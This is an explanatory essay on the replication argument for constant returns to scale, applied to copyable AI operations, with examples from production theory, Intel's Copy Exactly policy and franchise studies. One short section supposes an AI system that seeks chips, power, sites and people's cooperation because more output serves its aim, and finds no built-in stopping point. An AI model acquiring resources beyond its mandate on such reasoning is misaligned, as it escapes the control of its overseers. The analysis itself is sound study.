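# The replication argument for constant returns to scale, applied to AI operations that can be copied

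## Returns to scale and the parts of an AI operation

The replication argument in production economics is that a firm that builds an exact copy of a plant, with the same machines, staff, materials and other inputs, should get at least twice the output, because the copy can at least do what the original does. Economists use this argument to justify the standard assumption of constant returns to scale, which is that multiplying all of a firm's inputs by some number multiplies its output by the same number.

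An AI company seems to fit the replication argument unusually well. A trained model consists of files, which cost almost nothing to copy. The workers are runs of a single model, so the second thousand have the same abilities as the first thousand. Whether doubling the workers doubles output depends on what else the company uses and what its output is for.

### Scale and proportion

A *production function* is the rule that gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Output here means an amount per period, such as cars per year or tasks per hour. *Returns to scale* describe what happens to output when a producer multiplies all inputs by the same number. Returns are constant if output rises by that multiple, increasing if it rises by more, and decreasing if it rises by less. HET Website's *Returns to Scale*, a reference page on economic theory, puts this in symbols:

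f(λx₁, …, λxₙ) = λʳ f(x₁, …, xₙ)

The x's are the quantities of the n inputs, and λ is the multiple. Returns to scale are constant if r is 1, increasing if r is greater than 1, and decreasing if r is less than 1.

The definition requires all inputs to increase in the same proportion. *Diminishing marginal returns*, which are easily mistaken for decreasing returns to scale, are the shrinking gains from adding more of one input while the others stay fixed. For example, an imaginary AI operation uses C chips and P units of electric power to complete √(C × P) tasks an hour.

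| Chips | Power | Tasks per hour | Gain from one more chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 100 | 141 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |

Doubling the chips alone multiplies output by 1.41, while doubling chips and power together multiplies it by 2. So this production function has both constant returns to scale and diminishing marginal returns to each input. Extra chips add less and less output only while the power supply is fixed. Once power has increased in proportion to chips, an extra chip again adds half a task an hour.

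The square root overstates how much extra chips add on their own, because a real chip with no power does nothing. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, observes that many inputs complement each other and have to come in nearly fixed proportions, as needles and thread do. If every chip needs exactly one unit of power and an operation has equal units of both, doubling only the chips adds no output, while doubling both still doubles output.

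Increasing returns to scale can also coexist with diminishing marginal returns. HET Website mentions a production function with an exponent of 0.6 on capital and 0.7 on labour. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by about 1.52, doubling labour alone by about 1.62, and doubling both by about 2.46. If a company reports that each extra chip adds less output, we therefore can't infer its returns to scale without also knowing how its power, staff and data changed.

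A *fixed factor* is an input whose quantity does not grow when the others do. Many supposed cases of decreasing returns arise from overlooking a fixed factor. For example, if the number of fishing boats in the North Sea doubles, each boat catches less because the sea has stayed the same size. A proper test of returns to scale would double the sea and its fish as well.

### The factory across the street

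In *Paul Romer*, a survey of the work that earned Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) illustrates the argument with a company that wants to double the number of computers it makes. The company can build an equivalent factory across the street and fill it with equivalent workers and materials. The second factory makes as many computers as the first, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Jones claims only that constant returns are a useful benchmark for production with factories, workers and materials.

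Economists usually cite an older statement of the argument, from Tjalling Koopmans's *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957). The economist Miles Kimball credits Koopmans in *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, a post on his blog Supply Side Liberal, and explains why returns to scale should be at least constant. A firm with twice as much of everything can run two copies side by side, so it has no reason to settle for a worse arrangement, though it may find a better one. Cesaroni, Kerstens and Van de Woestyne (2020) credit Koopmans's 1957 work with starting an "axiomatic" approach, in which economists deduce economies of scale from the structure of production. Critics of the argument include Lipsey and Jensen (2014), who find in *Replication and Returns to Scale in Production* that replication alone does not yield the smooth function that textbooks assume.

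*Replication* in this sense means setting up a second, identical production process beside the first. Lipsey calls building one larger process *reconfiguration*. An airline that flies 150-seat aircraft replicates by buying more of them. If it switches to 300-seat aircraft, it may need only the same size of cockpit crew and the same reservation system, and its fuel bill will less than double. Similarly, an AI company can use new chips to run more copies of its present model or to train a larger one, and the replication argument covers only the copies.

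Replication also requires a plant worth copying, one that has reached its *minimum efficient scale*, the smallest size at which cost per unit is lowest. A firm that has reached this size can grow by adding plants, even if a larger plant would have higher costs per unit. Thayer Watkins derives a similar result for working hours. A firm that can choose how long to run its plant always runs it at the intensity where output per unit of labour is highest and uses any additional labour to run it for longer, so output rises in proportion to labour.

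### What an AI operation consists of

An *AI operation* is a model's weights and software together with the hardware, power, data pipeline and running instances that produce its output. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The data pipeline collects, cleans and delivers the material the model learns from or works on. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own task and context, meaning the text and files it is working with. A *serving replica* is a group of chips that holds one copy of the weights in memory and can run many instances at once.

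The requirements for copying each part depend on whether it is rival or nonrival, a distinction that *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) placed at the centre of growth theory. Only one process at a time can use a *rival* input, such as a chip or a megawatt, while any number of processes can use a *nonrival* input, such as a design or a file, at once.

| Part | Rival or nonrival | What a second operation needs |
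|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nonrival | The same file |
| Software | Nonrival | The same code |
| Stored data | Nonrival | The same data |
| Chips, memory, networking | Rival | A second set |
| Power, cooling, site | Rival | A second supply and more space |
| Data pipeline | Mixed | The same code, with more machines, staff and fresh data |
| Running instances | Rival, though their skill is nonrival | Chip time for each one |
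| Managers and other staff | Rival | More people, or instances that can do their jobs |

A file must be stored on a disk, and disks are rival. Romer answered this objection for designs by arguing that copying a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, and that the theory does not depend on the copying cost being exactly zero. A nonrival input is not necessarily free for anyone to use. Romer (1990) points out in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* that software is nonrival, yet copyright or copy protection can keep other people from using it. A company that guards its weights can use them in a hundred data centres while keeping competitors from using them.

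Running instances are hard to classify in the table. Romer's example of a rival skill is the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. An instance is similarly limited, because no other instance can use the same chip time. But nobody has to teach the second instance, since the skill is stored in the weights. So while Romer could treat a trained worker as a single rival input, an instance has to be treated as two inputs, a skill that costs almost nothing to copy and the costly hardware needed to run it.

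Descriptions of AI as copyable labour therefore need some care. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes it as labour that firms can replicate almost instantaneously and scale up at relatively low marginal cost. That is true while chips are idle, but once they are all in use, another AI worker costs as much as the hardware and power it runs on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI firms from 2014 to 2024 as choosing four quantities: training compute, inference compute (the chips that run finished models), research compute and human labour. All four are rival, because a chip that is serving customers cannot train the next model at the same time, and an engineer's time spent on one task is not available for another.

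### The argument in four premises

Applied to an AI operation, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is possible to duplicate every input that the operation uses.
2. The duplicate works as well as the original.
3. The original and the duplicate do not interfere with each other.
4. Twice the output is worth twice as much.

If the first three premises hold, twice the inputs give at least twice the output. Economists normally stop there, since returns to scale concern quantities. The fourth premise carries the conclusion over to value, and an AI operation needs it more than a computer factory does, because so much of its output consists of answers, code and research findings, where a second identical item may be useless. (The files make the first premise easier to satisfy than it looks, because a nonrival input needs no duplicating.)

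Management casts doubt on the first premise, and so does everything that stays outside the copy, such as sites, grid connections, customers and rival firms. Kimball values the argument partly because asking what would make a plant hard to duplicate reveals inputs that a firm had not counted, like land or the owner's attention. Patrick Julius, a commenter on Supply Side Liberal, took this to its limit and proposed "planets" as the last factor of production. A complete second Earth would surely produce at least as much as the first, so constant returns hold for some list of inputs, but the list may include things that nobody can get. Romer calls the appeal to fixed supplies a red herring because any one activity can double its inputs by drawing them away from other activities. That seems right as a claim about the production function, but as practical guidance it fits one firm in a large economy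 better than an operation that already uses a noticeable share of the world's chips or power.

Manufacturers have tried copying whole plants, so there is some evidence on whether a duplicate works as well as the original. For AI, the hard cases are hardware, particularly when many chips have to work together on one training run, and again management. AI has its clearest advantage in the ordinary workforce. Chris Makler, another commenter on Supply Side Liberal, granted that doubling a firm's servers doubles the traffic it can handle, but argued that hiring is different because a firm with 10 posts and 30 applicants takes the ten best matches, and with 20 posts it has to go further down the list. Kimball replied that the quantity of labour, adjusted for quality, has not really doubled then. On either view, instances of one model avoid the difficulty, because the twentieth matches the job exactly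 as well as the first.

Interference, the subject of the third premise, arises mainly when instances share a task. If everyone in an organisation talks to everyone else, the lines of communication grow roughly with the square of the headcount, so 10 members have 45 lines and 20 members have 190. Kimball's remedy for human firms is to divide the staff into groups that talk a lot internally but little to each other. Two copies can also interfere with each other by drawing on the same power grid or selling to the same customers.

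The fourth premise fails most plainly for discoveries. Romer imagines two identical, isolated economies whose engineers make the same discoveries in the same order. If one country shared its results, the other's engineers could stop work without any loss to the world. Similarly, if a second instance always repeats the errors of the first, asking it for a second opinion adds no information. The *effective number of copies* is the number of independent copies that would provide as much information as a given number of correlated ones. For two instances that always agree, it is one. A second operation may also be of little use to someone who needs a single result by tomorrow. Kimball notes that ten times the input should yield ten different computer games in the time that one took, which is different from finishing one game in a tenth of the time.

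### An AI that seeks resources

If more output from its operation serves an AI system's aim, how much the system gains from acquiring more chips depends on returns to scale. In the square-root example with power fixed at 100 units, the hundredth chip adds about half a task an hour and the ten-thousandth adds about a twentieth. The system would soon have little reason to take any trouble or risk to get more chips. If power grows in step with chips, the ten-thousandth chip adds half a task an hour, just as the hundredth did. Under constant returns, the last chip acquired is as useful as the first, provided everything else grows with it.

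The proviso also affects which inputs such a system would seek. It would have little reason to accumulate chips alone and good reason to obtain whatever input was lagging, which might be electricity, building sites or people's cooperation. Under constant returns, the production function would have no point at which expansion should stop. A limit would have to come from the rising cost of getting inputs, from an aim that a limited amount of output satisfies, or from the failure of one of the four premises.

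Under constant returns, larger operations have no productivity advantage. Two operations with 1,000 chips each, and everything else in proportion, together produce as much as one operation with 2,000, so merging them would not raise output per chip. Under increasing returns, the merged operation would produce more per chip than either did before.

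## What the argument proves and what it assumes

### A lower bound

Suppose that one process uses a list of inputs x, and that f(x) is the most output obtainable from them. Running n identical processes takes n times every input, or nx. If the processes do not affect one another, together they make n times f(x). Running n copies is only one way to use those inputs, so for every whole number n,

f(nx) ≥ n f(x)

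If luck affects output, as it does in research, the inequality applies to average output.

The inequality rules out decreasing returns at whole multiples of the original process. It sets no upper limit on output, because the same inputs may produce more if they are not used to make n copies. In Lipsey's example, a small mass-production plant makes a tenth as much as a large robotised plant but needs 12% of its capital and 20% of its labour. Ten small plants match the large plant's output with 120% of its capital and 200% of its labour. A firm with enough inputs for ten small plants could instead build the large plant and have enough left over for one small plant, so ten times the inputs of one small plant would give eleven times its output.

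Replication therefore does not prove that returns are exactly constant. In an encyclopaedia entry that Lipsey quotes, Frevert argues that it does, since a firm can duplicate any physical process. According to Kimball in Supply Side Liberal, Koopmans claimed only that returns do not decrease. In *An Endogenously Derived AK-model of Economic Growth*, Jensen (2013) cites Koopmans, Shell, Romer and Jones for the same view.

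The argument also proves little about shrinking an operation. If we apply the inequality to two half-sized processes, we get f(x) ≥ 2f(x/2), so half the inputs give at most half the output. They may give none if the process needs a machine that does not work below a certain size.

To show that n times the inputs produce exactly n times the output, rather than at least n times, economists need a second assumption, called divisibility. A process is divisible if it can run at any fraction of its size without losing efficiency, so that f(tx) ≥ t f(x) for any t between 0 and 1. Applied to the larger operation nx with t = 1/n, this gives f(x) ≥ f(nx)/n, and so f(nx) ≤ n f(x). Combined with the replication inequality, f(nx) ≥ n f(x), this gives f(nx) = n f(x). Constant returns therefore require that a firm can both add processes together and divide them, and copying a plant shows only that it can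 add them.

### Keeping the proportions

The replication inequality compares x with nx, so it applies only when every input grows by the same multiple. Suppose an AI operation consists of 100 identical clusters, each with 100 chips and 100 units of power. The company doubles its chips to 20,000 but can raise its power only from 10,000 units to 15,000. It can now run 150 clusters, with 5,000 chips left idle. So replication guarantees 1.5 times the output, and in general the guarantee grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input. The idle chips might add more output, for example if the company ran every chip more slowly on less power, but the company would have to ask its engineers whether they would.

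Textbook production functions assume much more than this. The square-root function in the previous section gives some output for any combination of chips and power, however lopsided. Lipsey objects that a firm's ability to copy its plants does not justify inferring such a function. If one fast-food outlet works well with a certain staff and kitchen, a chain can open a hundred like it, but that doesn't mean an outlet could run with almost no staff or almost no kitchen.

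A firm with more than one good design has more freedom in the ratio of inputs it uses. Suppose one design uses 300 chips and 100 units of power, another uses 100 chips and 300 units of power, and both complete the same number of tasks. By mixing the two, a large firm can use up chips and power in any ratio between three to one and one to three. Outside that range, the firm has to leave some chips or power unused or find a third design.

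### One and a half plants

Even in the right proportions, a firm can't build half a copy. Suppose that the cost per unit in a plant that makes q units is

10 + 0.001(q − 100)²

The plant's average cost is lowest, at 10 per unit, when it produces 100 units. In the cases below, a firm with several plants minimizes its total cost by dividing output equally among them.

| Total output | Plants | Output per plant | Cost per unit |
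|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10.000 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 12.500 |
| 150 | 2 | 75 | 10.625 |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 10.000 |
| 1,050 | 10 | 105 | 10.025 |
| 1,050 | 11 | 95.5 | 10.021 |

At 150 units the firm would choose two plants, but each unit costs 6% more than it would at an output of 100 or 200. At 1,050 units, the cost per unit is only 0.25% above the minimum with ten plants, and slightly lower with eleven.

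Unit cost peaks at the outputs where the firm is about to add a plant. One plant and two plants are equally costly at an output of 133, where a unit costs 11.11. Ten and eleven are equally costly at 1,048, where a unit costs 10.02. When the firm moves from n plants to n + 1, the extra cost per unit is 10/(2n + 1)². This falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of plants, because each plant takes a smaller share of the surplus output and small departures from the best plant size raise unit cost very little.

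Unit costs in this example rise between 100 and 133 units, although the firm can copy its plant and the list of inputs is complete. Lipsey uses a similar case against economists who think that a firm able to copy its plants never faces rising unit costs. A defender could reply that the number of plants is an input, which stayed at one while output grew. But that input was not hidden, and the firm kept it at one because overloading one plant was cheaper than running two well below their best size.

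The difficulty of expanding by a fraction of a plant matters more when each plant is large relative to the firm. In a textbook passage that Lipsey quotes, Hal Varian considers how a firm could do one and a half times what it was doing before, and says the difficulty is important only when production is small relative to the minimum scale. Lipsey replies that this is common in manufacturing and services, where a few firms often share a market. In AI, a company with thousands of identical groups of chips can ignore the problem, but a company with a single data centre may have to either overload it or build a second one that stands half empty.

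### From copies to a production function

Jensen shows how a nearly smooth constant-returns function can emerge even though a firm must have a whole number of plants. The result requires that the efficiency of each process depend on how intensively the firm runs it, and that the efficiency curve be flat at its peak. A profit-maximizing firm then adds processes as it grows and keeps each one near the peak.

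The 2013 version has a single process that turns k units of input into a log(bk) units of output, where a and b are positive constants and the logarithm is natural. Output per unit of input is highest at k = e/b, where e is about 2.718. Below that size the process has increasing returns (once it produces anything at all), and above it the process has decreasing returns. If a firm divides K units of input equally among N processes, it makes

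Y = N a log(bK/N)

If N could be any number, the firm would choose N = bK/e, so that every process ran at its best size. Total output would then be (ab/e)K, a straight line with constant returns. If N must be a whole number, the firm picks whichever N gives the most output. The output curve then touches the straight line each time bK/e is a whole number and lies below it in between.

The shortfall below the constant-returns line shrinks quickly as input grows. If a and b are both 1, one process and two processes produce the same output from 4 units of input, about 6% below the line. Ten and eleven processes produce the same output from 28.5 units, about 0.1% below it. Jensen points out that if b is a nonrival technology that all the processes share, output is proportional to b times K, so doubling both quadruples output.

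Jensen also asks when firms would choose these efficient sizes. Under perfect competition, where no firm can influence prices, a firm that ran its processes at any other size would lose money. The number of processes adjusts until each runs at its efficient size, and returns are exactly constant. A firm that can influence its price can make a profit at other sizes, so its returns become constant only as it adds more processes.

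The gap can stop growth in a small economy. Each extra unit of capital produces less than the one before until the economy adds another process. If the return falls too low to make saving worthwhile before the economy is large enough to add one, investment only replaces what wears out and growth stops. A larger economy with the same technology may have enough processes that the return never falls that far, and so keep growing.

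Watkins gets to constant returns by a shorter route. He writes the output of a firm with L units of labour as

F(L) = max over n of n f(L/n)

where f is now the production function of one plant. If n can be any number, every plant runs at the labour input l* that gives the highest output per worker. The firm's output is then L times that highest output per worker, so it is proportional to labour. He extends this to labour and capital by fixing the ratio between them and finding the best plant size for that ratio. This gives constant returns at each ratio for which a workable plant exists, so it does not remove Lipsey's objection about proportions.

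Watkins's other proof, for whole numbers of plants, is less convincing. He says that if n* plants are best for L units of labour, then s times n* plants are best for s times as much labour. If s is 1.5 and n* is 1, this requires one and a half plants. The claim can fail even when s is a whole number. In the cost example, one plant is best for an output of 130, at 10.90 a unit. Two plants could make 260 units at the same unit cost, but three could make them at 10.18. Doubling output with three plants costs less than copying the firm exactly, which is consistent with the replication inequality but not with exactly constant returns.

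### Do decreasing returns exist?

Kimball argues on Supply Side Liberal that there is no such thing as decreasing returns to scale, and he explains every apparent case another way. If one input stayed the same while the others grew, the firm had diminishing returns to the others. If the firm doubled every input and still produced less than two copies of the original firm would, he blames poor organisation or "X-inefficiency", which means getting less out of inputs than they could yield. If the firm's growth drove up wages or the price of materials, its costs rose for a reason unrelated to returns to scale, which concern quantities.

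John Eatwell and Joaquim Silvestre took the same side in the *New Palgrave*, a dictionary of economics, and Lipsey quotes both. Eatwell rules out decreasing returns "barring indivisibilities", which exempts the whole-number problem. Silvestre holds that an exact clone of a process should give exactly the same output, and that a failure to double output suggests the production function omits an input the firm can't duplicate.

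The opposing view dates back at least to Chamberlin's *Proportionality, Divisibility and Economies of Scale* (1948), which refers to "the unnecessary search for a fixed factor" in discussing diseconomies of scale, the rise in unit costs as production grows. Frank Hahn and A. N. McLeod disputed the article in the same journal in 1949, and Chamberlin replied. *Returns to Scale and Substitution* (1950) still mentioned decreasing returns with the proviso "if the latter is conceded to exist".

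Distinguishing a plant from a firm resolves part of the disagreement. Lipsey gives physical reasons why a larger version of one thing can be worse. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a bridge, it weighs eight times as much and, on Lipsey's simplified account, has half the structural strength. Size alone explains this disadvantage, without any fixed factor. Enlarging the bridge therefore has decreasing returns, but building a second bridge of the original size has constant returns, because each is as strong as the original. This assumes that two short bridges are useful, which they may not be for crossing a wide river.

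Carlaw (2020), in *Replication, Uncertainty, Complementarity, and Returns to Scale in the Production of Resilience*, models unit costs that first fall and then rise with size because capital goods have components that depend on each other and work under uncertainty. The rise does not come from a fixed factor. Carlaw regards replication as consistent with such variable returns, but of limited use for describing production that has them. Chamberlin could therefore be right about the size of a plant while Kimball is right about a firm that can add plants.

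Economists still disagree about firms that do add plants but get less than double the output. Lipsey objects that Eatwell and Silvestre assume replication is possible whenever no input is indivisible or hidden. If the list of inputs includes anything that might cause a shortfall, constant returns follow from how the economist drew up the list. The claim is then a tautology, and we can't learn from it what any real firm will experience.

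The algebra bears Lipsey out. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs a firm can identify by x multiplies its output by x to the power 0.9, so that doubling them multiplies output by 1.87. We can add an imaginary input z, of which the firm has exactly one unit, and write the output as

x^0.9 × z^0.1

The new function has constant returns, since doubling both x and z doubles output. As long as z stays at one, it fits the firm's records as well as the old one did. Replacing f(x) with z f(x/z) does the same for any production function f. This works even when f has increasing returns, though more of the hidden input then reduces output. Since the method always works, being able to name a hidden input after a shortfall is no evidence that the input exists.

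Economists can make the same mistake about falling costs by attributing them to indivisibility. Lipsey notes that some call a process indivisible if a scaled-down version is less efficient, and then cite the indivisibility to explain the lower efficiency. He prefers to ask whether anyone can build a smaller version that does the job. Half an aircraft carries no passengers, but manufacturers can make small aircraft, so indivisibility does not explain why large ones are cheaper per seat. If an economist blames every rise in unit cost on a hidden input and every fall on an indivisible one, no observation could count against constant returns.

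Some defenders of the argument accept part of the criticism. Chris Kimball, a commenter on Supply Side Liberal, thought it nearly tautological that anyone who claims decreasing returns is holding some factor constant. He called perfect replication "a thought experiment more than an observation". Miles Kimball agreed with him.

Suppose trust declines as a firm's staff grows, so that people who once relied on a handshake now draw up contracts. Kimball's remedy for overloaded communication, splitting the staff into small groups, could be tried here too, though a critic could answer that the groups may distrust one another even more than the individuals did. That distrust does no harm if the groups need nothing from each other, and two of them then make twice as much as one. But if they need to work together, the firm is more than a set of copies, and the replication argument doesn't predict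 its output. The defence succeeds only by treating the larger firm as several small ones with the same owner, which is realistic for a chain of laundries but not for a team designing one aircraft.

Statistical estimates do not settle the matter either. *Returns to scale in U.S. production* finds that a typical broadly defined American industry has constant or slightly decreasing returns, but it also finds problems with taking the estimates at face value. One is that many industries with apparently decreasing returns make only small profits. Under decreasing returns, the last unit costs more to make than the average unit. If doubling inputs multiplied output by only about 1.87, as in the example above, and firms charged the cost of the last unit, a tenth of their revenue would be profit. The estimates also tend to be higher for larger groupings of industries. The paper attributes the puzzles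 to treating many unlike firms as a single typical firm.

The estimates show roughly how output has changed when American industries used more of the inputs that statisticians count. Even a perfect estimate of returns to scale would not test the replication argument, because firms seldom grow by copying everything. An estimate below one might reflect a missing input, a badly run expansion or a plant that grew too large, and an estimate of exactly one would not show that any firm had copied anything.

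Lipsey accepts that a firm can make more razor blades by building an identical plant in an open field and managing it independently, and that it should then have constant returns at whole multiples of the first plant's output. He denies that economists can tell in advance which other firms are like that. This seems right. Kimball's argument establishes only that doubling everything at least doubles output, which is safe to say because "everything" covers whatever turns out to matter. It would be useful to predict that doubling chips, power and staff at least doubles output, but that may be false. Kimball's argument supports this prediction only if those three inputs are all that matter, which has to be checked separately.

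### Finding what did not double

The hidden-input argument is still useful as a method, as long as whoever proposes a hidden input also says how to check for it. When doubling the known inputs does not double output, the investigator looks for an input that was not doubled, predicts what doubling it will do, and tests the prediction.

Suppose that 1,000 instances of a model complete 10,000 tasks an hour. The company doubles its chips, power and instances, and now completes 17,000 an hour instead of 20,000. It can first switch off the original half and run the new half alone.

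If the new half completes only 7,000 tasks on its own, the copy is defective or incomplete. Perhaps its network is slower, or it lacks software that the engineers installed by hand in the original and forgot to record. The company should compare the two halves part by part before it concludes anything about scale.

If the new half completes 10,000 tasks when it runs alone, the copy is good and the two halves must be interfering with each other. Most likely they share something that stayed the same size, such as a data store that both read from. The engineers can test this by giving the new half its own store. If output rises to 20,000, the store was the missing input. If it stays at 17,000, they have to name another, which might be a manager who approves the work of both halves or the capacity of the site. An investigator who proposes a new input after each failed test, but can't measure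 any of them, has gone back to the tautology.

It is also possible that no input is missing. The two halves may complete 20,000 tasks when each works on its own list, and drop to 17,000 only when the company makes all 2,000 instances consult one another. In that case the company has doubled every input but organized them less productively than two separate copies. It can recover the other 3,000 tasks by separating the halves, unless the tasks require the instances to work together.

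## What firms found when they copied whole plants

### Copy Exactly

In the 1980s, the American chip maker Intel repeatedly had trouble copying manufacturing processes from its research lines to its factories. Yield, the share of working chips on a wafer (the silicon disc that holds them), fell after the transfer. In the Intel Technology Journal (1998), Mike Splinter, a manufacturing vice-president, recalls that the drop was so predictable that it was called the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), a recorded talk, Intel's former chairman Craig Barrett says that Japanese competitors often undersold Intel on its own products.

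Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer who had helped start up new factories, explains the trouble in the same issue of the journal. Engineers had treated each transfer as a chance to improve the process. They chose newer machines, changed settings or fitted the process to whatever the factory already made, and were satisfied if the finished chips matched those of the research line. This worked while processes were simple. Once the smallest features on a chip were narrower than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), previously negligible differences in such things as barometric pressure and rinse water temperature began to matter. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. When a new line performed badly, engineers had to search for the cause among all their changes, and the work rose steeply with the number of changes.

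Intel introduced "Copy Exactly!" with its 0.5-micron chips. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. They could depart from the original only where copying was physically impossible, as with the mains voltage in Europe, or where a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. Some engineers asked why they couldn't use a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, if it gave the same pressure. McDonald answers that the pressure might match under ideal conditions, but only an exact copy guarantees that it will still match as the equipment ages or the surroundings change.

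The engineers compared the lines at four levels. They started with the inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, then compared the results of each step, such as film thickness, then small test structures that depend on several steps, and finally the finished chips. If the lines differed at one level, the engineers had to find the cause, often at the previous level. McDonald warns against compensating by adjusting something else. If a film comes out too thin, for instance, running the machine for longer may give the right thickness but alter some other property that nobody measures.

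The lines also had to stay alike. Engineers could still pursue improvements, but each change had to go into every line, normally within a week. Suppliers had to test their own improvements on the research line first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, Intel even used the same wall paint in all its chip plants.

| Chip generation | Method of transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
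| 1.0 micron | Match the finished chips, allow other changes | A new factory matched the research line at first, but yields later diverged; two existing factories needed months to catch up |
| 0.8 micron | Mostly the same | Three-month delay to a new factory and a new product; about a year to reach equal yields |
| 0.5 micron | Copy everything that might affect the process | Two new factories matched the research line's yields |
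| 0.25 micron | Copy almost every system in the factory | Equal yields from the first test wafer |

The method also made faults easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the metal wiring of the 0.5-micron chips, engineers had only a few known differences to check. They settled on two possible causes and within a week found that someone had mistyped a setting. McDonald estimates that the search would have taken many weeks under the old approach. In terms of the replication argument, the engineers were looking for an input that had not doubled, and they could find it much faster because they knew nearly everything else was the same.

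Because improvements are nonrival, an engineer's discovery at one of Intel's three matched factories could raise yields at all of them. Any factory with spare capacity could also take over products from an overloaded one with almost no new testing. Three such factories can therefore make more than three times what one would make alone, which the replication inequality allows.

The evidence is limited because it is Intel's own account and compares successive generations of chips, between which much else changed. Equal yields mean that the new factories wasted no more silicon than the old ones, which is not quite the same as equal output from equal inputs, although McDonald adds that manufacturing efficiency also matched closely. He advises against using the method while engineers are still developing a process, and against spending money on matching things that have no effect.

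Intel kept the policy for decades. Its *Manufacturing Capital*, part of its annual reporting for 2020, states that the company still transferred new processes "identically" from a central development plant to each factory. But exact copying cannot give steady results if the original process is unsteady. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) quotes Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, on the company's 18A process, in which some wafers yielded far more working chips than others. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) reports that by July the research firm BlueFin believed Intel had resolved the problem and could sustain production, which was then concentrated at two sites.

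### Franchise outlets

Franchise chains provide many more copies to compare, and some are more faithful than others. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Sidney Winter, Gabriel Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen studied a large American chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the 2007 version used a sample of nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed during that time, after an average of 3.4 years.

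The chain's headquarters recommended 12 products and specified what share of revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the twelfth. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from that mix. They controlled for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors. An outlet whose mix was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between outlets) further from the recommendation was twice as likely to fail. The risk also doubled with a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of revenue from products not on the list.

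An unusual mix of sales might just mean that local customers wanted different things. The researchers answer that outlets with unusual mixes tended to sell unlisted products, which suggests that their owners chose to depart from the plan. But owners may try new products because their outlets are already struggling, and controlling for past growth removes only part of that effect. Closures were also rare, at fewer than 5% of outlets, so even at twice the average risk, more than nine in ten would have stayed open. The researchers had no cost figures, so they could not tell whether the outlets that followed the plan most closely were also the most profitable.

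Robert Jensen (a management scholar, not the growth theorist of the same surname) also studied how Mail Boxes Etc. expanded in 23 countries. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, the company sold "master licences" to people who would each build a network of franchises in one country. It gave them a 52-week plan with 335 steps, and the average licensee followed about half of them. Licensees who followed 33 more steps had 20 more stores after eight years. Following the whole plan was associated with 163 more stores than the average. At a rate of 20 stores per 33 steps, the difference would have been only about 100, so the steps may have worked better in combination.

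Two licensees thought the American plan unsuitable for their countries. The licensee in Austria changed it and recruited better-educated franchisees who could innovate. They demanded higher returns, which his innovations did not produce, so fewer people wanted to join and the network grew more slowly. The licensee in Canada copied the plan exactly for four years, until he felt he understood why it worked, and then adapted it. His network became the second largest in the company.

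Licensees who follow instructions carefully may also be better at business in other ways, so the plan may not account for all of the difference. The advantage of following it faded after eight years, by which time adapting to the local market mattered more. Jensen's explanation is that every step had a reason, but nobody knew for certain which steps were important. A licensee who dropped a step therefore risked losing an important one, though this risk fell with experience.

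Both studies provide evidence on whether a duplicate works as well as the original. A near-copy often does worse, and an owner who does not understand the original has no good way to tell in advance which changes are harmless. Neither study tests whether two outlets produce twice as much as one, because each outlet has its own customers and owner-manager, and the researchers measured survival and the number of stores instead of output per unit of input.

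### Estimating returns to scale

Most firms grow without copying anything exactly, and economists estimate returns to scale from their ordinary records. A common approach compares the growth of output with the growth of inputs:

output growth = r × input growth + growth due to better technology

Here r is the exponent from the definition of returns to scale, and input growth is the average growth of all inputs, weighted by their shares of costs. For example, a firm spends 50% of its costs on materials, 40% on labour and 10% on capital. If it uses 4% more materials, 5% more labour and 10% more capital, its inputs have grown by 5%. If technology has not changed, r is 1 if output has grown by 5%, and 0.9 if output has grown by 4.5%.

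Economists can't observe technology directly, and a firm that finds a better method often expands at the same time. In a simple comparison, gains from the better method would then look like gains from larger scale. To avoid this, economists look for growth caused by something unrelated to technology, such as a rise in government demand.

*Returns to scale in U.S. production* (Basu and Fernald 1995, published in a journal in 1997) reports the best-known results, which show constant or slightly decreasing returns in a typical American industry. Only manufacturers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, showed any sign of increasing returns at the industry level.

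Estimates for larger parts of the economy can come out higher even when no industry has increasing returns. Suppose two industries each use 100 units of input. One makes $1 of output per unit and the other makes $1.20, because it charges prices further above its costs. In a boom, the first industry uses 5% more input and the second 15% more, and each raises its output in proportion. Total input grows by 10%, from 200 to 220 units, while total output grows by 10.45%, from $220 to $243. An economist who saw only the totals would estimate r at about 1.05, although both industries have exactly constant returns. The extra growth in output came from a larger share of inputs going to the industry where they earn more. Basu and Fernald explain their results this way, since durable-goods industries expand more than others in booms.

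Estimates also depend on how economists measure output. Some use value added, which is output minus the materials a firm buys from others, and compare it only with labour and capital. Suppose r is really 1.1, materials make up half of all costs, and materials always grow in line with output. If labour and capital grow by 10%, output grows by 12.2%, because the firm also uses 12.2% more materials. Value added grows by 12.2% too, so the estimate of r is 1.22, which is too high because it includes the contribution of the extra materials. If r were 0.9, the same calculation would give 0.82, so using value added exaggerates departures from constant returns in both directions.

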